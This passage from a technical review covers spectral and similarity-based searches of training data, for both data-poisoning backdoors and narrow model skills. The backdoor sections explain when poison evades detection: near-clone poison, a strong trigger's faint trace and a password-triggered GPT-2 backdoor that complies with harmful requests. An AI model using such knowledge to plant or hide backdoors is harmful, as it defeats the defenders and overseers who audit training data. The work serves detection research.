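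This is only a correlation, and a more conspicuous trigger might be both easier to learn and easier to find. The weakest backdoor still worked 74% of the time, and the filter missed nearly a quarter of its images. Success rates also can't show which backdoors are easier to filter out when every attack succeeds. Le and colleagues planted code backdoors that all worked 100% of the time before filtering, even with 1% of the dataset poisoned, yet filtering stopped some completely and others not at all.

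Amplification also has a limit. Once the network predicts the poisoned labels confidently, representing the trigger more strongly barely reduces the loss, and the gradients of those examples shrink. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls the result a low-loss penalty, meaning that gradient-based influence measures underestimate the influence of training examples that the model already predicts well. In its toy experiment, one such measure gave planted examples much more influence if they came early in a pass through the data than if they came later. A similarity measure that keeps gradient lengths will therefore give too little weight to a well-learned backdoor.

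### A model of copied poison

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out the relation between effect and trace for kernel ridge regression. This method predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training example, and very wide neural networks behave much like it. Suppose the data contain m nearly identical poisoned examples with target label 1 (m plays the role of k). The change they cause in the prediction for a triggered input is

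$$\text{effect}=\frac{s\,m}{n\lambda+\kappa m}$$

The ridge penalty λ limits how heavily the model relies on any one example. The kernel is the similarity function, κ is its value between the poison and itself, and s is its value between the poison and the triggered input. The poison's effect on the prediction at first grows in proportion to the number of copies, m, and then levels off at s/κ. With s and κ equal to 1 and nλ equal to 100, 10 copies change the prediction by 0.09, 100 copies by 0.5, and 250 copies by 0.71.

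The size of the collection changes the backdoor's effect only through nλ. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, 250 copies have the same effect in a collection of any size, much as Souly and colleagues found for language models. But the ρ that the spectral threshold requires still grows with √n. If λ instead stays fixed, the backdoor weakens as the collection grows.

Granziol measures the trace through the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which describes how the loss bends as the pixels change. The poison adds one large eigenvalue to this curvature:

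$$\text{spike}=R\times\text{effect}^2$$

The factor R is the kernel's squared slope at the triggered input, divided by its squared height. The spike equals R times the square of the backdoor's effect, so an effect of 0.09 gives a spike of only 0.008R. For a linear kernel, R stays roughly constant, and Granziol does not count the squaring of the effect alone as a lasting gap between the backdoor's effect and its visibility.

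For some nonlinear kernels R can vanish. A Gaussian kernel of width w, for example, gives

$$R=\frac{r^2}{w^4}$$

where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poison. The kernel forms a bump centred on the poison, and the top of a bump is both its highest point and its flattest. If w is 1 and r is 0.1, the backdoor keeps 99.5% of its full effect while R falls to 0.01. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime and describes such attacks as provably undetectable by spectral methods. The proof leaves out a second curvature term, but close to the poison that term is almost equal in every direction, so it would not reveal the trigger's direction.

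### The lag in image classifiers

Granziol tested the prediction on 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with poison rates from 0.1% to 3% of the images outside the target class. At each rate, Granziol compared the attack's success with the overlap between the trigger pattern and the leading eigenvector of the input curvature. On both datasets, as the rate rose, the attack started to work before the overlap became noticeable. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had seen the same lag on CIFAR-10. As they lowered the poison rate, the spike and the overlap disappeared well before the attack weakened.

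In the main experiments, the training code chose which images to poison afresh each time it loaded them, so the data contained no fixed cluster of poisoned examples to find. A second version with a fixed set gave similar results, but on CIFAR-100 the overlap with the leading eigenvector collapsed at higher poison rates, although the attack still worked. The trigger pattern had moved to lower-ranked eigenvectors, so this part of the lag disappears if the searcher inspects more than one eigenvector.

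A backdoor in a language model may leave a fainter trace. Granziol and Flynn fine-tuned GPT-2 to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a password. In the leading eigenvector of the input curvature, the password's five word fragments rose from between 30,000th and 49,000th place to between 57th and 97th. Anyone who knew the password would see a large change, but the top-ranked fragment had a weight about 40 times as large as any of the five. A searcher reading down the list would reach dozens of unrelated fragments first.

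A backdoor's effect also depends on training settings that don't change the data. Granziol and Flynn found that, with a CIFAR-10 poison rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded 2% of the time at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77% at 0.03. A similarity matrix computed from the raw images can't reflect that difference, since it doesn't involve the model.

### Curvature in the input and similarity between examples

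For CIFAR-10, input curvature is a 3,072 by 3,072 table with one entry for each pair of pixel values, rather than each pair of examples. Granziol's proof of undetectability applies only to this table.

In a similarity matrix, the same poison would be easy to see. The m copies have similarity κ to one another, so they form a block with an eigenvalue of κm. If κ is 1, 250 copies contribute an eigenvalue of 250, and a search for duplicates would find them even without computing eigenvectors.

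Granziol argues that the network's late layers give real poisoned images nearly identical features, even though the images themselves differ. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, the average features of triggered images from each of the nine other classes lay 1.1 to 1.8 from the target class mean, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 without the trigger. A typical clean image in the target class lies about 2.2 from that mean, so the poisoned group falls within the target class's normal spread.

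A poisoned group can lie inside a class and still show up in the class's spectrum. These distances put the squared shift divided by the class's total variance between 0.25 and 0.67. If the noise is even, this ratio equals ρ/p, and the within-cluster cosine c would be 0.2 to 0.4. With about 450 poisoned images added to the 5,000 clean ones, such a cluster would be above the ideal spectral threshold for any value of p. Real activations have uneven noise, which could still hide the cluster.

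The evidence for near-copies is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because Granziol's formula assumes that the poison causes nearly all the change at the triggered input. If triggered images are close to clean images of the target class, those clean images should affect the prediction too.

Input curvature can also be more sensitive to a backdoor than weight curvature. For linear regression, the curvature with respect to the weights is the unnormalised covariance matrix of the data, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix of inner products between examples. When Granziol and Flynn poisoned a closely related model, logistic regression on handwritten digits, the largest eigenvalue of the weight curvature barely rose, while that of the input curvature rose much more. So a weak trace in one matrix doesn't imply a weak trace in the other. Granziol's more general point, that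 the size of a backdoor's effect and the size of its trace can follow different formulas, does carry over to similarity matrices.

### Stronger triggers can have less effect

A stronger trigger in the training data raises ρ, but it doesn't always produce a stronger backdoor. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved this for linear classifiers and related models. They assume two classes with normally distributed features and the same covariance, a convex loss with a ridge penalty, and numbers of examples and dimensions that grow in proportion. They also assume that the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. For squared loss, the weight that the model learns along the trigger's direction is approximately

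$$h(a)=\frac{Aa}{B+Ca^2}$$

where a is the trigger's strength in the training data and A, B and C don't depend on it. The weight rises, peaks and then falls. A model needs only a small weight to fit examples with a very strong trigger, and once it fits them, the loss gives it no reason to learn more.

In the simplest case, the noise is even, the penalty is negligible and the clean features carry no information about the labels. The formula then becomes

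$$h(a)=\frac{(k/n)\,a}{1+(k/n)\,a^2}$$

Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of a dataset. Training triggers with strengths of 1 and 20 noise standard deviations both produce a learned weight of 0.048, so the two backdoors have about the same effect when the attacker uses the same test trigger against both models. But the poison adds variance of (k/n)a² to the data, where k/n is the poisoned fraction and a is the training trigger's strength. This is 0.05 for the weaker trigger and 20 for the stronger one, a 400-fold difference in the trace.

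Logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes followed the theory closely. A ResNet-18, a deep network that the proofs don't cover, showed the same rise and fall in attack success, averaged over 25 training runs. For squared loss, the theory also implies that backdoors are most effective in directions where clean data vary least. This is encouraging for defenders who have a trusted clean sample, because whitening with that sample's covariance magnifies those directions.

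### A linear backdoor fades as clean data grow

The same formula shows how effect and trace compare when the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. Since a² is ρ, the poison adds variance ℓ = kρ/n, and the average output for a triggered input is

$$\frac{\ell}{1+\ell}$$

where the target label is 1 and the other label is −1. Granziol and Flynn's earlier formula for this case gives twice that value. It can't be right, because the output would approach 2 for a strong trigger when no label is larger than 1.

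The output varies randomly from one input to another, with a standard deviation of about √(p/n). When ℓ is small, dividing the average by this gives

$$\frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{np}}$$

which is the cluster's strength as a multiple of the spectral threshold. In a linear model, then, effect and trace rise together. For 250 examples in a million with p = 10,000, the backdoor succeeds about 82% of the time when ρ is at the threshold of 400. It succeeds 68% of the time at half that separation and 95% at twice it, and guessing would give 50%. A backdoor can therefore partly work while its cluster is still invisible in the spectrum, but a highly reliable one should show.

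This link may not hold in language models. If k and ρ stay fixed while the collection grows 20-fold, the linear backdoor that worked 95% of the time should work only about 67% of the time. Souly and colleagues saw no such decline when their clean data grew more than 20-fold. Larger models may amplify the trigger more, which would raise ρ and make the cluster easier to find than if ρ had stayed fixed. Alternatively, clean data may interfere with the backdoor less than in a linear model, without the poisoned documents becoming any more alike. The results don't distinguish these explanations, because Souly and colleagues measured the models' output and not how similar the models' representations of the documents were.

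### Pretraining poison and clean performance

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how the second explanation could work. It studies how much a model's predictions on clean text worsen when its pretraining data is poisoned. It doesn't measure whether a backdoor works, and its poison rates are higher than those in backdoor studies. In its training runs, perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of ε, the share of pretraining tokens that were corrupted. The exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

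Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss changes smoothly around the best clean model, the damage should grow as ε². To explain other powers, they solve a regression model in which each example affects only one coordinate. The sizes of the clean examples have a heavy tail, with the chance of exceeding a size t falling as t^(−q). Poison shifts the labels, and the learner caps extreme examples at a level that depends on the poison rate. If the numbers of examples and coordinates stay in proportion, the damage grows as

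$$\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$$

and if examples become far more numerous than coordinates first, it grows as

$$\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$$

For q = 2, the powers are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case.

The powers differ because clean data outweigh the poison when every coordinate has many clean examples, but a single poisoned example can dominate a coordinate when each has only a few. Applying this to language models requires further assumptions, including a heavy-tailed pattern of curvature and a training time matched to the poison rate. Halder and colleagues leave those assumptions, and the behaviour at very small ε, to future work.

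Still, the same reasoning could apply to backdoors. A trigger phrase that never occurs in clean text is like a coordinate with no clean examples. Adding ordinary documents doesn't change what the model learns about the phrase, so the backdoor keeps its effect, but each added document makes the cluster harder to detect.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor, so the cluster may consist of just one example. They did not study whether a defender could detect it. An attacker who edits a model's weights directly leaves nothing in the training data for a similarity search to find.

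## Finding narrow skills where no answer key exists

Without a list of true members for skills such as closing a quotation or continuing a numbered list, researchers read the clusters, compare them with the results of other methods, or train small models on artificial tasks whose parts they know. Three searches found clusters smaller than √n, where eigenvectors start to lose their advantage:

| Study | Examples (n) | √n | Similarity | Method | Cluster sizes |
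|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | Gradients | Spectral clustering | 400 clusters, averaging 25 |
| Adam and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | Loss kernel | Looking at a map | One of about 52 (estimated) |
| Gordon and colleagues | 780,000 | 883 | Susceptibilities | Local clustering | 510 clusters, averaging 976, some of about 60 |

### Skills as clusters of gradients

Michaud and colleagues were testing a theory of how models improve with size. In the theory, a model's abilities consist of separate skills, or "quanta", and the model learns the most common ones first. The chance that a token calls on the r-th most common skill is proportional to

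$$r^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

Once a model has learned the first m skills, the total frequency of the remaining skills is proportional to m^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the avoidable part of the loss should also be proportional to the model's size to the power −α. Across the six smallest of the seven Pythia language models measured, α was 0.083, so the skill frequencies should follow a power law with exponent 1.083.

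To look for skills, the researchers took tokens that the model predicted with at least 90% probability. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the same text, because these are very common and the method clustered them badly. They read the clusters by hand and found that many, but not all, had a clear theme. They repeated the search on a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster was the word "time" after "Once upon a", and in another the model had to repeat the right noun from earlier in the story.

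They then ranked the clusters by size to see whether the sizes followed the predicted power law. They didn't know how many clusters to ask for, so they tried many numbers and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. That slope gave an exponent of 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the result was roughly compatible with the predicted 1.083.

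This only weakly supports the theory. If the exponent is 1.083 and the number of skills is infinite, the 100th skill accounts for about five of the 10,000 tokens and the 1,000th for less than one. The slope therefore comes from groups so small that it may mostly reflect how the algorithm divides up leftover tokens.

Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a task with known skills. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks, each of which involved determining whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with exponent 1.4. Gradients were clearly more similar for inputs from the same subtask than for inputs from different ones, but the cluster sizes gave an exponent of about 1.1. If clustering flattened the language-model sizes in the same way, the true exponent for the language model would be above 1.24, further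 from the prediction.

A simulation assigned 1,000 skills random directions in a space of up to 1,000 dimensions and added noise. The version that most resembled the language-model results had the most dimensions and the most noise. Its settings imply a ρ of 250, a p of 1,000 and about 7,000 examples. By the simple formula, a skill then needs about 11 examples to show in the spectrum, and only the 90 most common skills have that many. The search on the language model may also have missed most of the skills in its sample.

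In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied variants of the method to Pythia-70M, the same model (the 70 million parameters include its embeddings). They grouped tokens by activations, gradients or both, and found thousands of clusters. They then identified which of the model's internal features each cluster's predictions depended on. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found that the clusters often exposed interesting behaviour, but describe evaluating them as an open problem.

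### Division with zero on top

Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, and it developed a small skill that nobody had set as a separate task. They computed the loss kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division, and mapped them with UMAP, which places similar examples close together. Beside the large groups for addition and division was a small cluster of divisions of the form 0/b, where the answer is always 0.

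The paper doesn't give the satellite's size, but it can be estimated. The first number in each division was drawn uniformly from 0 to 96, so about one division in 97 starts with 0. Out of 5,000 divisions, that makes about 52, give or take 14.

A cluster of this size, about half of √n, isn't necessarily hard to find. Even if the effective dimension were as low as 100, 52 members would produce their own eigenvalue once their typical correlation exceeded 0.16. Adam and colleagues used at least 24,000 weight settings, so sampling noise alone would produce correlations of only about 0.006 if the settings were independent.

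A shared answer can't fully explain the satellite. Each of the other 96 answers also belongs to about 52 divisions, but neither those groups nor the groups that share some other first number stood apart on the map. The 0/b problems are the only group of that size that shares both a first number and an answer. The cluster could therefore reflect a shortcut the model learned for zero, or just the overlap in tokens. It was also found by looking at a map, so the result doesn't show that a clustering algorithm would have picked it out.

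### Sixty tokens out of 780,000

Gordon and colleagues ran a much larger search in January 2026. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a public text collection that includes court opinions, emails and computer code. They linked each token to the 45 others with the closest susceptibility vectors, weighting closer pairs more heavily. They measured closeness relative to how crowded each token's surroundings were, so that sparse regions would still connect.

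They grew clusters one at a time from random starting tokens. A random walk follows the links and returns to the start with probability 0.001 at each step. The algorithm ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them, then looks for the point in the ranking where cutting it off gives the group with the lowest conductance:

$$\text{conductance}=\frac{\text{weight of links leaving the group}}{\text{total weight of its members' links}}$$

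The conductance is near 0 for an isolated group and near 1 for a random one. If the best group included more than 99% of the tokens the walk had reached, Gordon and colleagues treated the starting point as part of the main mass and set that region aside. They also rejected groups of fewer than 20 tokens. They repeated this until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remained.

The 510 clusters hold about 64% of the tokens. One contains 7,071 prepositions, while another contains only 71 underscores and a third only 60 dashes between phrases.

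Sixty members is far below √n, which is 883, but the spectral threshold, kρ > √(np), requires √n members only when ρ equals √p. The minimum falls as the members become more alike. The prepared vectors vary in at most 31 directions. If noise were spread evenly across all 31, a minimum of 883 would correspond to a within-cluster cosine of 0.15. At a cosine of 0.7, ρ would be about 72 and the minimum would drop to 68.

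Even so, the eigenvectors of the cosine matrix would be a poor tool for this search. With 31 directions, the matrix has at most 31 non-zero eigenvalues, too few for each of 510 clusters to have its own eigenvector. A nearest-neighbour graph doesn't have this limit, because keeping only the strongest links is non-linear, like applying a cut-off to the cosines.

The graph also makes the size of the collection matter less. With evenly spread noise, a token's 45 closest unrelated tokens would all have cosines above about 0.63 with it. If the members of a 60-token cluster have a typical cosine of 0.7 with each other, most of them are closer to a given member than those unrelated tokens are, so about 37 of each member's 45 closest tokens are fellow members. A random walk that starts in the cluster then tends to stay there, and the hundreds of thousands of tokens further away have almost no effect.

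This works only for small clusters whose members are very similar. The dashes all share one token in one kind of position. A group of 60 with a typical cosine of 0.3 would link almost entirely to non-members, so the same algorithm would miss it.

To check the clusters, Gordon and colleagues had a language model label each one and then reviewed the labels. They also read 30 randomly chosen clusters more closely and found that in most of them a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens. They then found matching sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M for 259 of the 510 clusters. A feature matched if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's tokens. Most of the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

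They also sampled weights by adding plain Gaussian noise to the trained weights, instead of taking a random walk guided by the training loss. The same algorithm then found only 288 clusters, averaging 567 tokens, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The clusters therefore depend on the shape of the model's loss as well as on the text.

### Fewer clusters in larger models

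A larger model should have more skills, but Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in each of the five larger Pythia models:

| Parameters | Components measured | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

They suggest three possible reasons. Weight settings are harder to sample well when there are more weights, distances become noisier when the vectors have more entries, and larger models respond to more patterns, which may blur the clusters together.

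The experiment can't separate these reasons, but the first two are plausible because every model got 400 weight settings even though the number of components rose from 32 to 410. The third would also matter in a sample of fixed size, because splitting one pattern into five leaves each new group with a fifth of its tokens on average.

The patterns were still present in the larger models. Gordon and colleagues measured the conductance of the smallest model's clusters in the larger models' graphs, and it stayed well below 1. Most of the clusters they found in the larger models also matched patterns from the smallest. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of how many skills a model has.

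### How many skills are common enough to find?

A power law gives a rough idea of how many skills a search could find. Suppose that every token uses exactly one skill, that the list of skills is endless, and that their frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.1, close to the predicted 1.083. The r-th most common skill then has

$$\frac{780{,}000}{10.58\,r^{1.1}}$$

tokens in a sample of 780,000, where 10.58 is the sum of r^(−1.1) over all r. The most common skill has about 74,000 tokens, the 100th about 465 and the 1,000th about 37.

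Suppose also that noise is even, p is 10,000 and every skill has ρ = 500. The smallest skill that eigenvectors can find then has √(780,000 × 10,000)/500, or about 177 tokens. Setting the formula equal to 177 gives r = 240, so eigenvectors can find about 240 skills. If the minimum were 60 tokens, about the size of the smallest clusters that Gordon and colleagues show, they could find about 640.

| Smallest visible skill | Where the minimum comes from | Skills visible | Share of tokens they cover |
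|---|---|---|---|
| 883 tokens | Eigenvectors, ρ = 100 | 56 | 37% |
| 177 tokens | Eigenvectors, ρ = 500 | 240 | 45% |
| 60 tokens | Small clusters in the 2026 search | 640 | 50% |
| 20 tokens | Smallest group its algorithm accepts | 1,750 | 55% |

The minimum of 60 comes from a search with a different similarity measure, but it is also realistic under the assumptions used here. Sixty members form 1,770 pairs. With ρ = 500, about 20 of those pairs have an inner product above 740, and there is a 2% chance that at least one of the 300 billion unrelated pairs does. A local search could start from one of these 20 pairs.

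The number of visible skills hardly depends on the exponent. At 1.24, the value Michaud and colleagues measured, the minimums of 177 and 60 give about 250 and 590 skills. The share of tokens covered is much less certain. With a minimum of 60, it rises from 50% to 81%, because a steeper power law puts more tokens in common skills. The assumption that the list of skills is endless also matters. If the model had learned only 1,000 skills and every token used one of them, even the rarest would have about 70 tokens, so a minimum of 60 would reveal them all.

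Collecting more text gives every skill more members, but it helps a local search more than a spectral one, because the size of the smallest skill a local search can find rises much more slowly than √n. With ten times as many tokens, the spectral search would find about 690 skills instead of 240. A local search whose minimum stayed at 60 members would find about 5,200 instead of 640.

The 510 clusters from the 2026 search don't test this calculation, even though 510 is close to 640. Gordon and colleagues took equal numbers of tokens from 13 sources, so skills used only in algorithmically generated maths problems are far more common in their sample than in ordinary text. Their random walk also reaches only about 10,000 tokens, so it can't return the largest skills whole. Some patterns also appear in more than one cluster. At least three clusters consist of the exponent sign after a variable,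 and two of those match the same sparse-autoencoder feature.

### When one example uses several skills

The power-law calculation assumes that each token needs only one skill, as do most clustering algorithms. Michaud and colleagues call this probably unrealistic. They followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. If a token needed one skill, its loss should drop once, at the size where models acquire that skill. Some tokens showed a single sharp drop, but most improved at several sizes, which suggests that they draw on several skills. With only one training run per size, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

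Marks and colleagues found the opposite problem, clusters that each looked like one skill but mixed several mechanisms. They discovered this by tracing the features behind Pythia-70M's predictions. In one cluster, the model had to predict the next item in a sequence, such as 4 after 3. It used both general features for counting upwards and narrow ones that recognise a repeated label, as in "Chapter 1, Chapter 2". In the other, it had to predict the word "to". One mechanism responded to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and another to an object that comes before "to", as in "asked us to".

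Overlap between skills hurts a search for close pairs more than it hurts a spectral search. Suppose every token uses two unrelated skills and its signal divides equally between them. Each skill then has twice as many members, but two members share only half as much signal. The spectral threshold depends on k times ρ, so the two changes cancel and the same skills remain visible in the eigenvectors. A search for close pairs depends much more on ρ. The 60-member skill with ρ = 500 becomes a 120-member skill with ρ = 250, and the expected number of pairs above the cut falls from about 20 to less than 0.01. Even when the eigenvectors show both skills, k-means still puts each token in only one cluster.

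Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, let an example belong to several clusters. They grouped examples by when the model learned them, using the loss at successive checkpoints. To separate the skills within one example, they split each change in its loss into parts that come from movement along different directions in weight space. For a direction b, the part is approximately

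$$(b\cdot g_x)\,(b\cdot\Delta w)$$

where g_x is the gradient of the loss on example x and Δw is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. A further term corrects for curvature. Adding up the parts over training gives one curve per example for each direction. The directions are those in which the loss curved most sharply at each checkpoint, excluding any along which the average loss rose over training.

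They clustered the curves separately for each direction, so an example could belong to different clusters in different directions. They used HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups, leaves outliers unassigned and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance.

They tested the method on a model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit the model was predicting. Clustering the separated curves also recovered carrying. A digit that needs a carry uses both skills, so a method that assigns each example to one group could place it under only one of them.

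Timing can be a weak signal, however. A loss curve has one number per checkpoint and neighbouring numbers are usually close, so p is small and many unrelated curves will look alike. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that using only total loss would merge two skills learned at the same moment. Separating the directions helps only if the two skills use different directions. The method also needs checkpoints from throughout training, which someone examining a finished model may not have.

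### Skill or predicted token?

A cluster could also form because its members have the same next token, whether or not the model predicts it for the same reason. Most of the gradient clusters Michaud and colleagues found contain predictions of a single token. They tried to limit this effect by leaving out gradients from the embedding and unembedding weights, which may reflect a token's identity more than the model's internal computation. They judged that the members usually shared a reason as well as a token, but they based this on reading the clusters.

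The susceptibility clusters are somewhat more varied. The predicted tokens in the average cluster have an entropy of 1.23, about the same as two or three equally common tokens. Gordon and colleagues give examples in which a token's role matters more than its identity. An opening bracket falls into different clusters depending on whether it follows a function name or comes before a multiple-choice option. The letters h, u, y, o and w form one cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

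Many other clusters are fixed phrases, such as "lot" after "a" or "same" after "the". Counting pairs of neighbouring words would find these without using the model. The sparse-autoencoder matches don't settle whether a cluster reflects a skill either, because a feature that responds to one word would match a cluster made up of that word.

The searcher could group the same tokens by the predicted token and the one before it, then check which of the model's clusters cut across those groups. The function brackets would probably fail this test, because the preceding token already separates them from the multiple-choice brackets. The cluster of variable names and the gradient cluster for continuing a number sequence would pass, since both contain many different predicted tokens.

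### Choosing the number of clusters

Michaud and colleagues set the number of clusters to 400 by hand. If their theory is right and there are infinitely many skills, only about 24 skills have at least 25 of the 10,000 tokens each, and the 400th has about one. An algorithm that has to return 400 clusters must therefore split common skills, combine rare ones or do both. Finding more or fewer clusters than expected is weak evidence of how many skills there are.

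Local clustering doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but other settings affect the result. Gordon and colleagues chose the 45 neighbours, the walk's chance of returning to the start and the minimum cluster size of 20. They report that reasonable changes made little difference, but acknowledge that other choices could move the clusters' boundaries.

The kind of algorithm matters even when the number of clusters is right. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) compared five algorithms on single-word segments of recorded speech, where the right answer is known. The aim was to put every recording of the same word in one cluster. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, as skill frequencies may. The English recordings contained 8,372 different words, and every algorithm had to produce that many clusters.

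Three of the algorithms, including k-means, describe each cluster by a central point. The other two build clusters from similarities between pairs. Both scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Algorithm | Type | Similarity of sounds within a cluster | How well each word stays together |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Centre-based | 88 | 26 |
| BIRCH | Centre-based | 88 | 34 |
| Gaussian mixture | Centre-based | 89 | 32 |
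| Agglomerative | Pairwise | 91 | 53 |
| Graph clustering | Pairwise | 90 | 54 |

All five produced clusters of similar-sounding recordings, but the centre-based algorithms split common words into many clusters. The number of clusters equalled the number of words, so each extra cluster for a common word left one fewer for the rest, and some rare words had no cluster of their own. For someone looking for narrow skills, losing a rare word is worse than splitting a common one, because they can merge the pieces of a common skill but may never notice a rare one inside a larger group.

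Slabbert and colleagues found the same advantage for pairwise methods in Afrikaans and French. They didn't test spectral clustering, which runs k-means on eigenvector entries instead of the original vectors, so the problem may be milder for that method. But the skill sizes in the 500-subtask test were too even, as a bias towards equal clusters would predict.

Pairwise methods need careful settings too. Graph clustering links two segments if their cosine exceeds a threshold, and when Slabbert and colleagues set the threshold too high, the graph broke into many small clusters that split up recordings of the same word. They also warn that both pairwise methods scale poorly to large collections. Growing one cluster at a time avoids part of that computation because, once the nearest-neighbour graph exists, the time each random walk takes doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

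## Checking a found cluster and interpreting an empty search

Clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any, so a searcher who finds 250 similar documents has to check them before calling them a backdoor or a skill. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and leave retraining until last.

### Comparing the cluster with noise

The obvious test compares the cluster's average with the average of everything else. It nearly always gives a significant result, because the algorithm picked the groups to be different. Suppose an algorithm splits 100 numbers, all pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, into the lower 50 and the upper 50. The two averages will be about 1.6 apart. For two groups of 50 chosen in advance, a typical chance difference is 0.2, so an ordinary test would report a gap of eight standard errors. Statisticians call this double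 dipping, because it uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s.

Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered half of a simulated dataset, assigned the points in the other half to those clusters, and tested only the second half. The test still produced far too many false positives, because the assignment sorts the new points by the same values that the test then compares. Their solution is to compute the p-value using only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters.

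Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, extended this approach to features from a neural network. Their proof requires a network that was not trained on the data being tested. In a search of training data, the model has trained on every example, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

A practical alternative is to run the entire search on null data, such as sign-flipped copies, and compare the best real cluster with the best cluster from each copy. The null runs have to include every choice the searcher made. Someone who tries three similarity measures at four checkpoints and reports the best result has run 12 searches. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%.

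As with any null model, a harmless topic would also pass this check, and part of a harmless topic might too. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives an example in which k-means has to return three clusters from data with two true groups. The algorithm cuts one group in half, and the halves look very different although they have the same true mean.

### Stability across subsamples, seeds and checkpoints

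A real cluster should reappear when the searcher repeats the search on slightly different data. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both versions of the cluster divided by the number in either. If one search returns 250 documents and another returns 240, with 220 in common, the similarity is 220/270, or 0.81. R Documentation's *clusterboot*, the manual for a program that runs this check, gives rough guide values for the average over many repeats:

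| Average Jaccard similarity | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 or more | Stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | A pattern exists, but its membership is doubtful |
| Below 0.6 | Don't trust the cluster |

A real cluster near the spectral threshold can fail this standard. In a million examples with p = 10,000, a cluster of 250 examples with ρ = 600 has a ρ well above the threshold of 400. One of the program's options clusters random halves of the data, which raises the threshold to 566. The gap between the cluster's eigenvalue and the noise edge then falls from about 70 times the edge's random variation to little more than that variation, so the cluster will appear in some halves and not in others. Leaving out a random tenth raises the threshold only to 422. The bootstrap, which draws a new sample with replacement, keeps about 63% of the distinct examples and raises the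 threshold to about 503. It also creates exact copies, which the searcher has to remove.

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, lists other ways to vary the data, including adding noise and using a different random projection. The second option suits gradients, since the searcher usually has to project them anyway. The same review explains how a stable result can be wrong. If the data contain three groups, two of them close together, an ideal k-means algorithm that has to return two clusters will merge the close pair every time. Stability shows only that the search gives a repeatable answer.

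Retraining with another random seed is a stricter test because it also changes the model. Tamang's false alarms on clean images appeared with only two of five seeds, so a cluster that appears with only one seed may be an accident of that run. Comparing checkpoints shows when the cluster formed. If it is already present in an untrained network, it reflects the text or the network's design rather than something the model learned.

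### Near-duplicates

Copies of a text stay together through all these changes, so any that remain after the initial removal of duplicates need a separate check. The searcher can compare the wording of the cluster's documents directly, keep one document from each set of near-copies, and search again. If this reduces a cluster of 250 documents to 12, the cluster was mostly repeated text. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues made would remain after this check, because their wording differs.

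Tamang suggests that near-duplicate images or visual subtypes within a class may have caused the false alarms on clean data, but did not test this. Removing duplicates would not prevent false alarms caused by subtypes, which are real clusters.

### Removing the cluster and retraining

None of these checks shows that the cluster causes any behaviour. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) argues that gradient similarity to a behaviour is not by itself evidence that the data contributed to it, and uses removing the data and retraining the model as the reference test.

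The searcher first needs a behaviour to measure. For a suspected backdoor, the searcher reads the documents for a shared phrase and adds it to ordinary prompts. If the existing model responds normally, the phrase is probably not the trigger, and the searcher can postpone retraining.

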